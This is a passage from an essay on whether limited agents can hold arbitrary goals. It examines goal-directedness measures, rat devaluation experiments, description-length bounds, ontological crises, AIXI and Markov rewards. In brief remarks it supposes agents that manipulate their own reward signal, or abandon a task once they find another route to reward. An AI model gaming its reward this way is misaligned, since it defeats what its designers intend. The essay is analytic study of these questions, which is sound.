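Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese in it, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model does the same. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a coin toss the figure is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the most that is possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is equally unlikely to be doing so by accident.)

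MEG deals with the stone by giving a system a score of zero for any outcome it cannot affect. It deals with the fitted utility function by letting the observer define utility only over outcomes in the world, such as who gets the cheese, and not over the system's own actions. If the utility function includes those actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

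"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also reports that the MEG score for a given goal fell as the goal became easier to achieve, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was trying. Weak agents succeed mainly at easy tasks, so their MEG scores will often be low even if they have goals.

The problem of the machine that keeps a lamp lit by changing the laws also arises for MEG if we are free to choose the environment. Suppose a country is just if and only if a certain heater is on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A thermostat that controls the heater is then formally in the same position as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so its score for justice is 0.69, the maximum. We could construct a similar environment to give it the same score for paperclips. To show that the thermostat is really controlling the temperature, we would have to put it in an environment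 where keeping the room warm doesn't also make the country just. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that intervening on a system might distinguish its true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour in one range of situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. If a mouse seeks a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to hunger, and there is no obvious place to stop listing candidates. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Abel and colleagues agree that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on an ultimately arbitrary reference point.

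This seems too pessimistic in some cases, because one could rule out several candidate goals by replacing the cheese with a wax copy or feeding the mouse beforehand. But for a very simple system, there may be no fact about which of the remaining candidates is its goal. A bacterium would swim toward an indigestible chemical as readily as toward sugar if both acted on its receptors in the same way. Its goal may be to reach whatever affects those receptors, or the question of what it wants may have no precise answer.

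### What the system stores

When a system fails, especially one of limited capability, it is hard to tell from its behaviour alone whether it lacks the goal or only the ability to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that first tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities would allow.

A system's internal activity can also help show whether it has a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move towards a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards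 the key. They then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, as well as some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that were wrong on the real grid may have been reasonable given the map.

One possible criterion is that a system has a goal only if it stores a description of the goal and uses that description to choose what to do. A thermostat's setting is a stored target, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off by comparing the room's temperature with that target. A bacterium swimming toward sugar has a brief chemical memory of the recent sugar level, but it stores nothing that obviously describes the place it is heading for. By this criterion the thermostat has a better claim to a goal than the bacterium, which is odd because the bacterium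 is far more sophisticated.

Some authors conclude that storing a target is not enough to make a system an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that the temperature setting gives a thermostat a minimal mandate, but denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it compares temperatures without appraising what is significant. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), a thermostat only reacts and has no internal process for evaluating alternatives.

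Philosophers often use the digger wasp to show how behaviour can look purposeful when it is only a routine. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she will do this for ever, which suggests that she is following fixed steps rather than pursuing the goal of getting food to her young.

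The evidence for endless repetition is weaker than the story suggests. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the behaviour, saw a wasp repeat her inspection about forty times, but he also found that wasps in another colony stopped inspecting after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the anecdote in 2013 and found that later results were also mixed and that endless repetition is not the norm. Even forty repetitions would show only that one step in the wasp's behaviour is rigid, and the rest might still depend on a stored goal.

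### How the goal enters into decisions

Bostrom tentatively suggests that an agent's motivations must be "functionally integrated" with its decisions. By this requirement, printing "bring about a just society" on a label inside a thermostat's case does not give the thermostat that goal. Bostrom does not say how much integration is required. On a lenient reading, the temperature setting might count as a goal, because it controls the only decision the thermostat makes.

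On a stricter reading, the goal also has to combine with the system's information, so that a change in either can change what the system does. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it has no information that the heater warms the room. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would cool a cold room indefinitely.

Psychologists have a test for this stricter kind of integration. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have made pressing its automatic response to the lever. As long as the rat likes the food, it behaves the same way in both cases. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished the two cases by making the food unpleasant after the rats had learned to press.

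Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in a second the foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the other food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the aversion was created by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

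In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. They must have combined two things they had learned at different times, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad, because a pure habit would have continued unchanged. They could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, since pressing produced nothing during the test. Reluctance to do anything after being ill cannot explain the difference either, since the control rats had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong.

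*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version with two levers and two rewards. The experimenters made one reward less appealing by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The rats then pressed that reward's lever less than the other, even though neither lever was delivering anything. This happened whether or not the rats had received cocaine earlier.

Rats do not always work less for food they have come to dislike. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats when no pellets came, and pressed less only once pellets were arriving again. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, making the food unpleasant did not change how much rats pressed the lever, but they went to the food tray less often. So the same rat can be goal-directed in one action and habitual in another.

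A rat that has come to dislike a food may still perform some of the actions it learned for getting it. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later. In a test without the solution the next day, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, rats performed the first action less if they had tasted the solution again after the illness. It seems the rats had to experience the solution as unpleasant before their dislike of it could affect the first action.

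Passing the test shows that the rat pressed the lever as a means to the food, but not that food was its final goal, since it may have wanted the food only for the taste. An animal that never learns what its actions lead to cannot take the test in this form, whatever it wants.

| System | Does it reach similar outcomes from different starts? | Does it store a description of the goal and use it? | Does the goal combine with what it knows? |
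|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, in a minimal way | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Digger wasp | Usually, although some repeat a step | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rat | Yes | Probably, for some actions | Yes for some actions, no for habits |

### Where to set the lowest threshold

The thesis for limited agents faces a dilemma over which systems to count as having goals. A lenient criterion makes the thesis trivially true. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a deliberately weak definition that counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents, and under which "any goals are valid for any agent". Under that definition, the thesis is true of bacteria whether or not anyone has studied them. The thermostat that maintains justice by controlling a heater also satisfies the thesis only trivially, because calling justice its goal would mislead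 anyone who wanted to know what it would do in another country.

A strict criterion has the opposite problem. If a goal has to combine with knowledge, then the thermostat has no goals, and the bacterium probably has none either. They do not refute the thesis, since it is about agents that have goals, but they do not support it. Let $\ell_0$ be the lowest level of intelligence at which a system can have any goal at all. The thesis then says only that for levels above this threshold, and still within the low range,

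$$\forall \ell \geq \ell_0 \;\; \forall g \;\; P(\ell, g)$$

where $P(\ell, g)$ again means that an agent with intelligence $\ell$ and goal $g$ is possible, and "more or less" still softens both instances of "every".

This restriction is reasonable as long as $\ell_0$ is the same for every goal. A defender of the thesis might raise $\ell_0$ whenever some creature turns out to be unable to have some goal, on the ground that the creature was not really an agent. No counterexample could then refute the thesis, but it would mean little more than that agents can have the goals they can have.

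A rat working for food passes the strict test for having a goal, because it stops doing what it learned to do for food once food no longer matters to it. It is therefore an agent with at least one goal, but it is far too limited to understand what a court or a law is. If the orthogonality thesis holds for agents this limited, then some possible agent no more intelligent than a rat could want a just society in the same way the rat wants food. It would stop doing whatever it had learned to do for justice once justice no longer mattered to it.

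## Goals too complex for a small agent to hold

A rat might be unable to want a just society because its memory is too small to hold a description of one, or because it lacks the concepts the description would use, such as court and law. An agent can have either problem without the other. A warehouse full of computers may have enough memory for any description we could write but no concept of a law, and a tiny machine may have all the concepts it needs but too little memory for a long list of exceptions. Memory is the easier limit to study because we can measure how much fits in it.

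### Counting the goals that fit

A hypothetical machine faces a panel of four lamps, each on or off, so the panel can show 16 patterns. The machine flips switches until it detects a target pattern, then stops. Its goal is the set of target patterns. Each pattern can be in or out of that set, so there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible goals.

Suppose that 10 bits (zeros or ones) are enough to describe the whole machine, including its goal. There is one empty description, two descriptions of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of descriptions of $n$ bits or fewer is

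$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1$$

which is 2,047 when $n$ is 10. Each description specifies at most one machine, and each machine has at most one goal of this kind, so these machines have at most 2,047 goals between them. That is about 3 per cent of the 65,536. A clever designer can choose which goals make up the 3 per cent but cannot add to them. The real share would be smaller still, because some of the 10 bits have to describe how the machine works the switches.

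A few goals follow a simple rule, such as wanting the first lamp on or wanting an even number of lamps on. Most follow no rule, and the shortest way to specify one of these is to write yes or no for each of the 16 patterns, which takes 16 bits.

The shortage gets much worse as the panel grows. Twenty lamps can show 1,048,576 patterns, and listing a yes or no for each takes 128 kilobytes. A machine with one kilobyte could hold fewer than one in $10^{313,000}$ of the possible goals. Each extra lamp doubles the length of the list, so large machines face the same problem. The list for 40 lamps would take 128 gigabytes, and all the computers on Earth could not store the list for 100. Even a superintelligence could hold only a tiny fraction of the possible goals for a 100-lamp panel.

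If there are infinitely many outcomes, almost all goals are impossible for any finite agent to have, however capable it is. We can number all the agents that have finite descriptions, and number the outcomes too. We can then define a goal that includes outcome 1 exactly when agent 1 does not want it, outcome 2 exactly when agent 2 does not want it, and so on. This goal differs from every agent's goal on at least one outcome, so no agent on the list has it. No numbered list can include all such goals, let alone all the ways of ranking the outcomes, which is why the commenter on Armstrong's draft called goals uncountable.

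### The length of a description

Counting shows that most goals don't fit in a small agent, but to identify which ones, we need a measure of how complex a particular goal is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A list of a million yeses has a very small $K$ because a short program can print it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ of about a million bits.

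Suppose there is a fixed procedure that takes a complete description of an agent and outputs the agent's final goal. Let $c$ be the length of this procedure as a program, including whatever it takes to connect it to another program. We can run the shortest program that describes the agent and pass the result to the procedure. Together they make a program of length $K(\text{agent}) + c$ that outputs the goal. The shortest description of the goal cannot be longer than this one, so

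$$K(\text{goal}) \leq K(\text{agent}) + c$$

An agent therefore cannot be much simpler than its goal. If the shortest description of a goal takes up 128 kilobytes, the shortest description of any agent that has it takes up at least 128 kilobytes minus $c$.

A small agent can still have a goal that only looks complex. For example, the machine with the panel of 20 lamps might want a pattern whenever the corresponding binary digit of pi is 1. The list of wanted patterns would look random, but a few lines of code can generate it, and a one-kilobyte machine could compute each digit as needed.

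The assumption that a fixed procedure can identify the goal is a strong one. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, every move stays the same, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, so preferring the simplest explanation can't tell us which goal the player has. We have to assume something about how rational the player is, and any such assumption adds to $c$.

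If $c$ is very large, the bound tells us nothing. A procedure could contain the full text of a constitution and attribute to every thermostat the goal of upholding it. A very simple agent would then have a complex goal, and the inequality would still hold because all the complexity would be in the procedure. The bound is useful only if the procedure is short compared with the goals we are asking about, and even a sensible procedure may be fairly long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of what a human wants, as opposed to the mistakes the human makes, contains a lot of information that is not in the human's behaviour. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

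### Semi-orthogonality

Bostrom originally described the limits on his thesis as weak. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), the blogger Lincoln Cannon replied that at least two of them look strong, because countless purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity and countless others undermine the agent that has them.

In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) later proposed replacing the thesis with the claim that a simple mind can have only simple goals, while a complex mind can have simple or complex ones. On a graph with the complexity of the mind along the bottom and the complexity of the goal up the side, the possible agents all lie below a diagonal line. This is close to the imaginary world in which every goal has a minimum level of intelligence, except that Cannon does not think reaching the minimum is always enough. A human mind is more complex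 than a butterfly's, but its structure may rule out some of the goals a butterfly's mind is built for.

Cannon says the limit on simple minds is true by definition. The inequality for $K$ supports this if "simple" means having a short description. But he also counts a mind as simple if it uses its resources poorly, and such a mind could have plenty of room for a complex goal.

The limit is weak for Bostrom's purpose. He wanted to warn us about machines that count sand or make paperclips, and those goals are short. Cannon is right that innumerable goals are beyond any given agent, but this alone doesn't make the limit strong. Innumerable sentences are too long for anyone to say in a lifetime, and this hardly affects what people can talk about. Similarly, most of the goals that a superintelligence could not hold are endless lists without a pattern, and nobody would care that they are excluded.

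How much this limit matters also depends on how we weigh the goals. If we count them all equally, the limit looks overwhelming, as it did for the lamps. Orseau and colleagues halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. Nearly all the weight then belongs to goals shorter than some finite length, so an agent that can hold goals of that length misses very little of the total weight. Neither Bostrom nor Cannon explains how to weigh goals, so to some extent they are making claims about different things.

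An agent's limited memory matters if it excludes goals that we would recognise and care about. Such goals can be short to write in English only because English speakers already know what the words mean. "Bring about a just society" is 26 bytes long and would fit easily in a machine with one kilobyte, but the machine would also need a dictionary to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation from one to the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. An agent with many gigabytes can easily store a dictionary, but a machine with one kilobyte may have no room for one.

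### Goals that need missing concepts

Cannon doubts that a normal dog could have the goal of turning itself into a butterfly. The dog has no idea that one kind of animal could turn into another, even though it has more than enough memory for a goal that takes only a few words to state. Similarly, an animal that cannot do mathematics will not value the beauty of a proof. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, avoids places that are too hot or too cold but cannot want to get a job.

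This limit is separate from the limit on memory, as the four-lamp panel shows. Suppose a machine's model of the panel contains only the number of lamps that are on. The machine can distinguish five situations, from no lamps on to four, and must treat all the patterns within each situation alike. It can therefore have at most $2^5$ = 32 of the 65,536 goals, or about 0.05 per cent. It can have the goal of having an even number of lamps on, but not the goal of having the first lamp on, because its model doesn't distinguish one lamp from another. More memory would make no difference unless the machine used it to build a better model.

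Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argued that a newborn baby cannot desire to go on living because it has no concept of its life continuing. His argument relied on the principle that nobody can desire something without having a concept of it, which not everyone accepts. Crying for milk helps keep a baby alive, but the baby could want the milk without wanting anything as abstract as survival.

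An observer can describe an animal's behaviour in terms the animal could not understand. A biologist may say that a worm's goal is to spread its genes, because its behaviour tends to achieve that. If this counts as having a goal, an agent can have goals that it lacks the concepts to understand. But under this definition, the worm has only the goals its behaviour tends to achieve. It does not have the goal of creating a just society or finding a job, because its behaviour does not tend to bring about either.

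Yudkowsky's strong form allows for the difficulty of the goal itself, and a defender might reply that this includes the difficulty of acquiring the concepts involved. This is a fair defence of a claim about highly intelligent agents, but for limited agents it would exclude the goals in dispute, as Armstrong's condition on complexity does. Lacking a concept is also different from not knowing what to do. Someone may want to cure a disease with no idea how, but they understand what a cure would be and would recognise one.

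Because concepts come in degrees, a limited agent might have a crude version of a complex goal, but this may not be enough for the thesis. Perhaps a rat could want every rat in its cage to have food, which loosely resembles wanting a just society. A defender might say that this is close enough, since the thesis is only about "more or less any" final goal. But the rat's goal is just as close to charity, or to running a profitable rat farm, and a human can want any one of these without wanting the others. The thesis requires that the rat be able to have one of these goals rather than another, and it can't if its crude goal counts as a version of all of them.

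### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent's concepts may also change after it has acquired a goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them. The agent can no longer tell which states of the world it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

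He gives a simpler example and tries to solve it. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a translation $\phi$ that takes each place in the new model to one or more places in the old one, with a probability for each. He chooses $\phi$, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can predict as accurately as possible what the other predicts about the agent's movements and what it will see. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

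$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

so each new place gets the average utility of the old places it corresponds to.

De Blanc's program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and divided the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc admits that the method is makeshift and would take too much computation for large models.

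De Blanc's agent learns more about the world, but we can also use his results to see what happens to an agent that loses concepts. Suppose the agent begins with the five-place model of the corridor and is reduced to the four-place one. If its goal was to stand at the right-hand end, the goal survives. If its goal was to stand exactly in the middle, the smaller model has no such place. De Blanc's translation in this direction assigns utilities of about 0.27 and 0.28 to the two middle places and zero to the ends. The agent now wants to be somewhere near the middle, and its slight preference for one of the two places is probably an accident of the program's search. So even in a setting this simple, the claim that an agent can keep its goal at every lower level of intelligence holds for only some goals.

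A goal that concerns only the agent's own sensory inputs avoids the problem because, as de Blanc notes, it remains well defined however the agent's model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate that signal. But such goals suit a limited agent. A thermostat can keep its sensor at 20 degrees without any concept of a room. An agent that wants a just society needs some way of representing one, because a just society isn't a sensor reading.

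### How much an agent must know to pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that certain agents must know a good deal about their environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. They also assume that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

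The agent receives its goal as an input. This may be to reach a certain state, to complete a series of steps in order, or to complete any one of several series. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest series. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, where $n$ is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Then an outsider who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

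$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if the true probability is 0.3 and the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within 0.065 of the truth. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.0065.

The outsider gets this information by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know how often a certain door opens when the agent pushes it. We tell the agent that it succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most 30 times in the next 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than 30 times. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance. We repeat the offer with 31, 32 and so on, and we can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the agent switches from blue to red. The agent could not have chosen well without this information, so it must be somewhere in the agent's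 behaviour.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents that could handle deeper goals yielded more accurate models, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen. They also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step, because such an agent can be optimal even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities.

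*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments the agent cannot fully see, provided that $\delta$ is less than a half. Cifuentes also shows that an agent that does not act at random, in an environment it can fully see, only needs to be good at choosing between two series of steps.

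Richens and colleagues' theorem is about agents that are good at achieving a wide range of goals, so it does not show that an agent needs an accurate model of society to want a just one. An agent with only one goal, or one that fails at everything it tries, need not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues also make no claim about whether the agent uses the model or, in any deeper sense, knows what is in it.

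The theorem does rule out a small agent that is good at pursuing many goals in a complicated world. Even a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to know, although most were zero in the experiment. A society described by 300 yes-or-no facts has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A small agent would need an extremely compressed model of it, and would do badly at any goal that depended on what the model left out.

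In Cifuentes's extension, an agent that sees only part of the world can achieve a goal about the world's real state without knowing that it has. For the goals in the proof, an agent can succeed as often as possible by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random, even if every state looks the same to it. It therefore doesn't need anything we would call understanding to succeed. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all, much like the machine that keeps the justice lamp lit.

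### "Whatever that book says"

A good reply to the argument from memory is that an agent can have a complex goal without storing it, as long as it can refer to it. "Bring about whatever is described in that book" is a short goal, and the book can be any length. The agents that Richens and colleagues describe are a formal version of this, since they store no goal and pursue whichever one they receive. Cifuentes puts the number of goals of depth $n$ at around $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With five states and two actions, singling out one goal of depth 2 takes about a million bits, but an agent that reads its goal from outside does not need to store them.

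Take the machine with one kilobyte and the panel of 20 lamps. It cannot store a 128-kilobyte list of wanted patterns, but we can print the list in a book and let the machine look up whichever pattern it sees. It will then flip switches until it reaches a pattern on the list, as a machine with a larger memory would. This does not contradict the inequality for $K$, because the procedure that reads off the goal now has to look at the book as well as the machine:

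$$K(\text{goal}) \leq K(\text{agent}) + K(\text{book}) + c$$

The machine may have the complex goal written in the book, or only the simple goal of obeying the book. One test is to replace the book with another that lists different goals. If the machine pursues the new list without resistance, it never valued the old list for its own sake. A machine that did would keep pursuing the old list and treat the new book as a mistake.

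A more careful pointer can pass this test. We could give the machine a 32-byte hash of the original book and have it ignore any book that does not match. If someone swapped the book, the machine would look for the original. Its goal would then be the fixed, complex one in the original book, although the machine would have almost none of it in memory at any given moment.

I don't think we can dismiss a goal that refers to a book as a trick, because many human goals are also partly indirect. People wanted gold for thousands of years before anyone knew that it is the element with 79 protons. They knew roughly what gold was like and relied on experts to tell it from imitations. Someone may likewise want to carry out their late mother's wishes before they have opened her will. If we say that these people want only to obey an expert or a document, we have to say the same about many other ordinary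 desires. Alternatively, we could count the book as part of the agent, as we might count a hard disk as part of a computer. The agent would then have the complex goal, but it would no longer be small.

Pointing to a book solves the memory problem only because the machine can use what it finds there. Each entry is a pattern of lamps, which the machine can recognise. A book that describes a just society in terms of courts and laws is no use to a machine that cannot recognise a court. Rewriting the book in terms of the machine's sensor readings might not help, because the same readings could occur in a just society and an unjust one, and no entry for those readings would be right in both cases.

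The agent could instead rely on someone who does understand justice. A wise ruler might train a rat to press whichever lever is lit, and light a lever whenever pressing it would make society more just. The rat would help bring about a just society, but it would equally help a tyrant who took over the lights.

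## Whether results about ideal agents carry over to limited ones

Most arguments for the orthogonality thesis start with a very powerful agent and work down. Armstrong begins with a theoretical agent that has unlimited computation and can pursue any measurable goal. He infers that a realistic agent could have the same goal, and remarks that one can always make an agent stupider. If an agent could keep its goal through every reduction in capability, the argument would extend even to a machine with one kilobyte of memory, and the thesis would hold for limited agents.

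### AIXI and its computable relatives

Armstrong's theoretical agent is AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that could have produced the observations and rewards so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action that leads to the most reward on average.

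Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two hypotheses about them. A 3-bit program describes an environment in which only the left button gives a reward, and a 5-bit program describes one in which only the right button does. AIXI gives these hypotheses weights of $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-5}$, so it considers the left button four times as likely to give a reward and presses it. If it gets no reward, it rules out the 3-bit hypothesis and presses the right button from then on.

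The full formula does this for infinitely many hypotheses and looks ahead to the last step $m$ of the agent's life. In notation close to that of *Quantum AIXI* (2025), AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R \cdot P$$

Here $R = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-t} r_m$ is the total reward in one possible future, with each step counting for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$. $P$ is the probability of that future, averaged over the environments $\nu$:

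$$P = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \prod_{j=t}^{m} \nu(e_j \mid h_{<j}\, a_j)$$

where $h_{<j}$ is everything that has happened before step $j$. Each weight $w_\nu$ starts in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, and changes according to how well $\nu$ has predicted the percepts so far. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI expects to choose the best action at every later step too, given what it will have seen by then.

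Rewards enter this formula only as numbers, whatever produces them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a computer that receives AIXI's actions and can return any reward it can compute from the history. We could connect AIXI to a paperclip counter or to a device that checks digits of pi, and it would plan in the same way. This is why the orthogonality thesis seems true to Armstrong in the extreme theoretical case.

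Nobody could run AIXI, because its weights depend on $K$, which no program can compute in general. It would also have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which eventually stop making predictions, and no general test can identify these in advance. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that is sure to settle eventually on the right one. A version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is limit computable, but someone running it would generally not know whether its guesses had settled.

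Hutter also proposed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. Roughly, it considers only programs up to a length $l$ and lets each run for at most $t$ steps before every action, so it needs on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps per action. If $l$ is one kilobyte, there are about $10^{2466}$ programs to consider, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. So AIXItl is finite, but it is not a limited agent in any useful sense, unlike an agent small enough to be one of the programs it considers.

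### Goals as reward

AIXI can pursue any goal that someone can turn into a reward. Armstrong says this of "any measurable goal" and sets aside the problem of how to measure one. For paperclips, a counter might be enough. If the goal is a just society, some device has to score what happens in the courts and legislature, and that device has to contain most of what there is to know about justice. If the device is outside the agent, the agent can follow its scores without having that knowledge, but if it is inside, the agent needs enough memory to hold it.

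It is also doubtful that plugging in a new reward, such as one for making paperclips, gives AIXI a new final goal. AIXI has to work out what its reward depends on from the rewards it receives, and if it found a way to get them without making paperclips, it would stop making paperclips. Arguably, AIXI's final goal is always a large total reward, and making paperclips is only a means to it. The Arbital article on orthogonality accepts a related limit, that AIXItl can care only about direct functions of its sensory data and would be hard to rebuild to care about creating huge diamonds. This limit doesn't refute Yudkowsky's thesis, because an agent with some other design might have the goal of creating huge diamonds.

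In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward with a utility function that gives a number to the agent's entire history of actions and percepts. They prove that a best way of acting exists for every such function that is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough always have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, a best way of acting may not exist. For example, an agent might want to press a button once, as late as possible, but be worst off if it never presses it. Pressing at step 1,000 is better than at step 999, and 1,001 is better still, so no plan is best, even for an agent with unlimited computation. This utility function is not continuous, because a history in which the agent presses very late matches the history in which it never presses for a long time, but their utilities are not close.

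A sum of rewards also determines how the agent values its own end. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that gets 1 point a step for playing safe. It can instead take a risk that gives 2 points but has an even chance of ending the agent before it gets them. If the rewards at step $t$ count for $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 points from every reward would not change the choices of an agent that was sure to live for ever. But since the end counts as zero, playing safe is now worth −2 and taking the risk only −1/3, so this agent will take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter's version lets a designer set the value of an early end separately.

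The agent's utility function still depends only on what the agent does and perceives, so two societies that look the same to the agent get the same utility even if only one of them is just. A designer could reduce this problem by having the utility function estimate, from everything the agent has seen, how just the society probably is. This solution is reasonable, but it requires an agent that can store a detailed model of society.

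### A task that no Markov reward captures

In practice, designers mostly use a narrower kind of reward than AIXI's, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and the state that follows. This suits a limited agent, which may be unable to remember earlier states and actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can express every task a designer might have in mind. They count a reward as expressing a task if it makes all the acceptable ways of behaving optimal and every other way worse.

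They prove that some tasks have no such reward. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent can always go north, always south, always east or always west, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other way of behaving.

A simplified version of another of their examples shows why. An agent moves back and forth between a red room and a blue room, and in each it can sing or whistle. The task is to sing in one room and whistle in the other, and it does not matter which. Let $s_R$ be the total reward from always singing in the red room and $w_R$ from always whistling there, with $s_B$ and $w_B$ for the blue room. The reward has to make $s_R + w_B$ and $w_R + s_B$ both larger than $s_R + s_B$ and $w_R + w_B$. But

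$$(s_R + w_B) + (w_R + s_B) = (s_R + s_B) + (w_R + w_B)$$

so the two acceptable totals cannot both be larger than the two unacceptable ones. A Markov reward has to judge the singing in the red room without taking account of what the agent does in the blue one.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of them. The share it could express fell as the acceptable behaviors differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer may therefore have to know which environment the agent will be in before choosing its reward.

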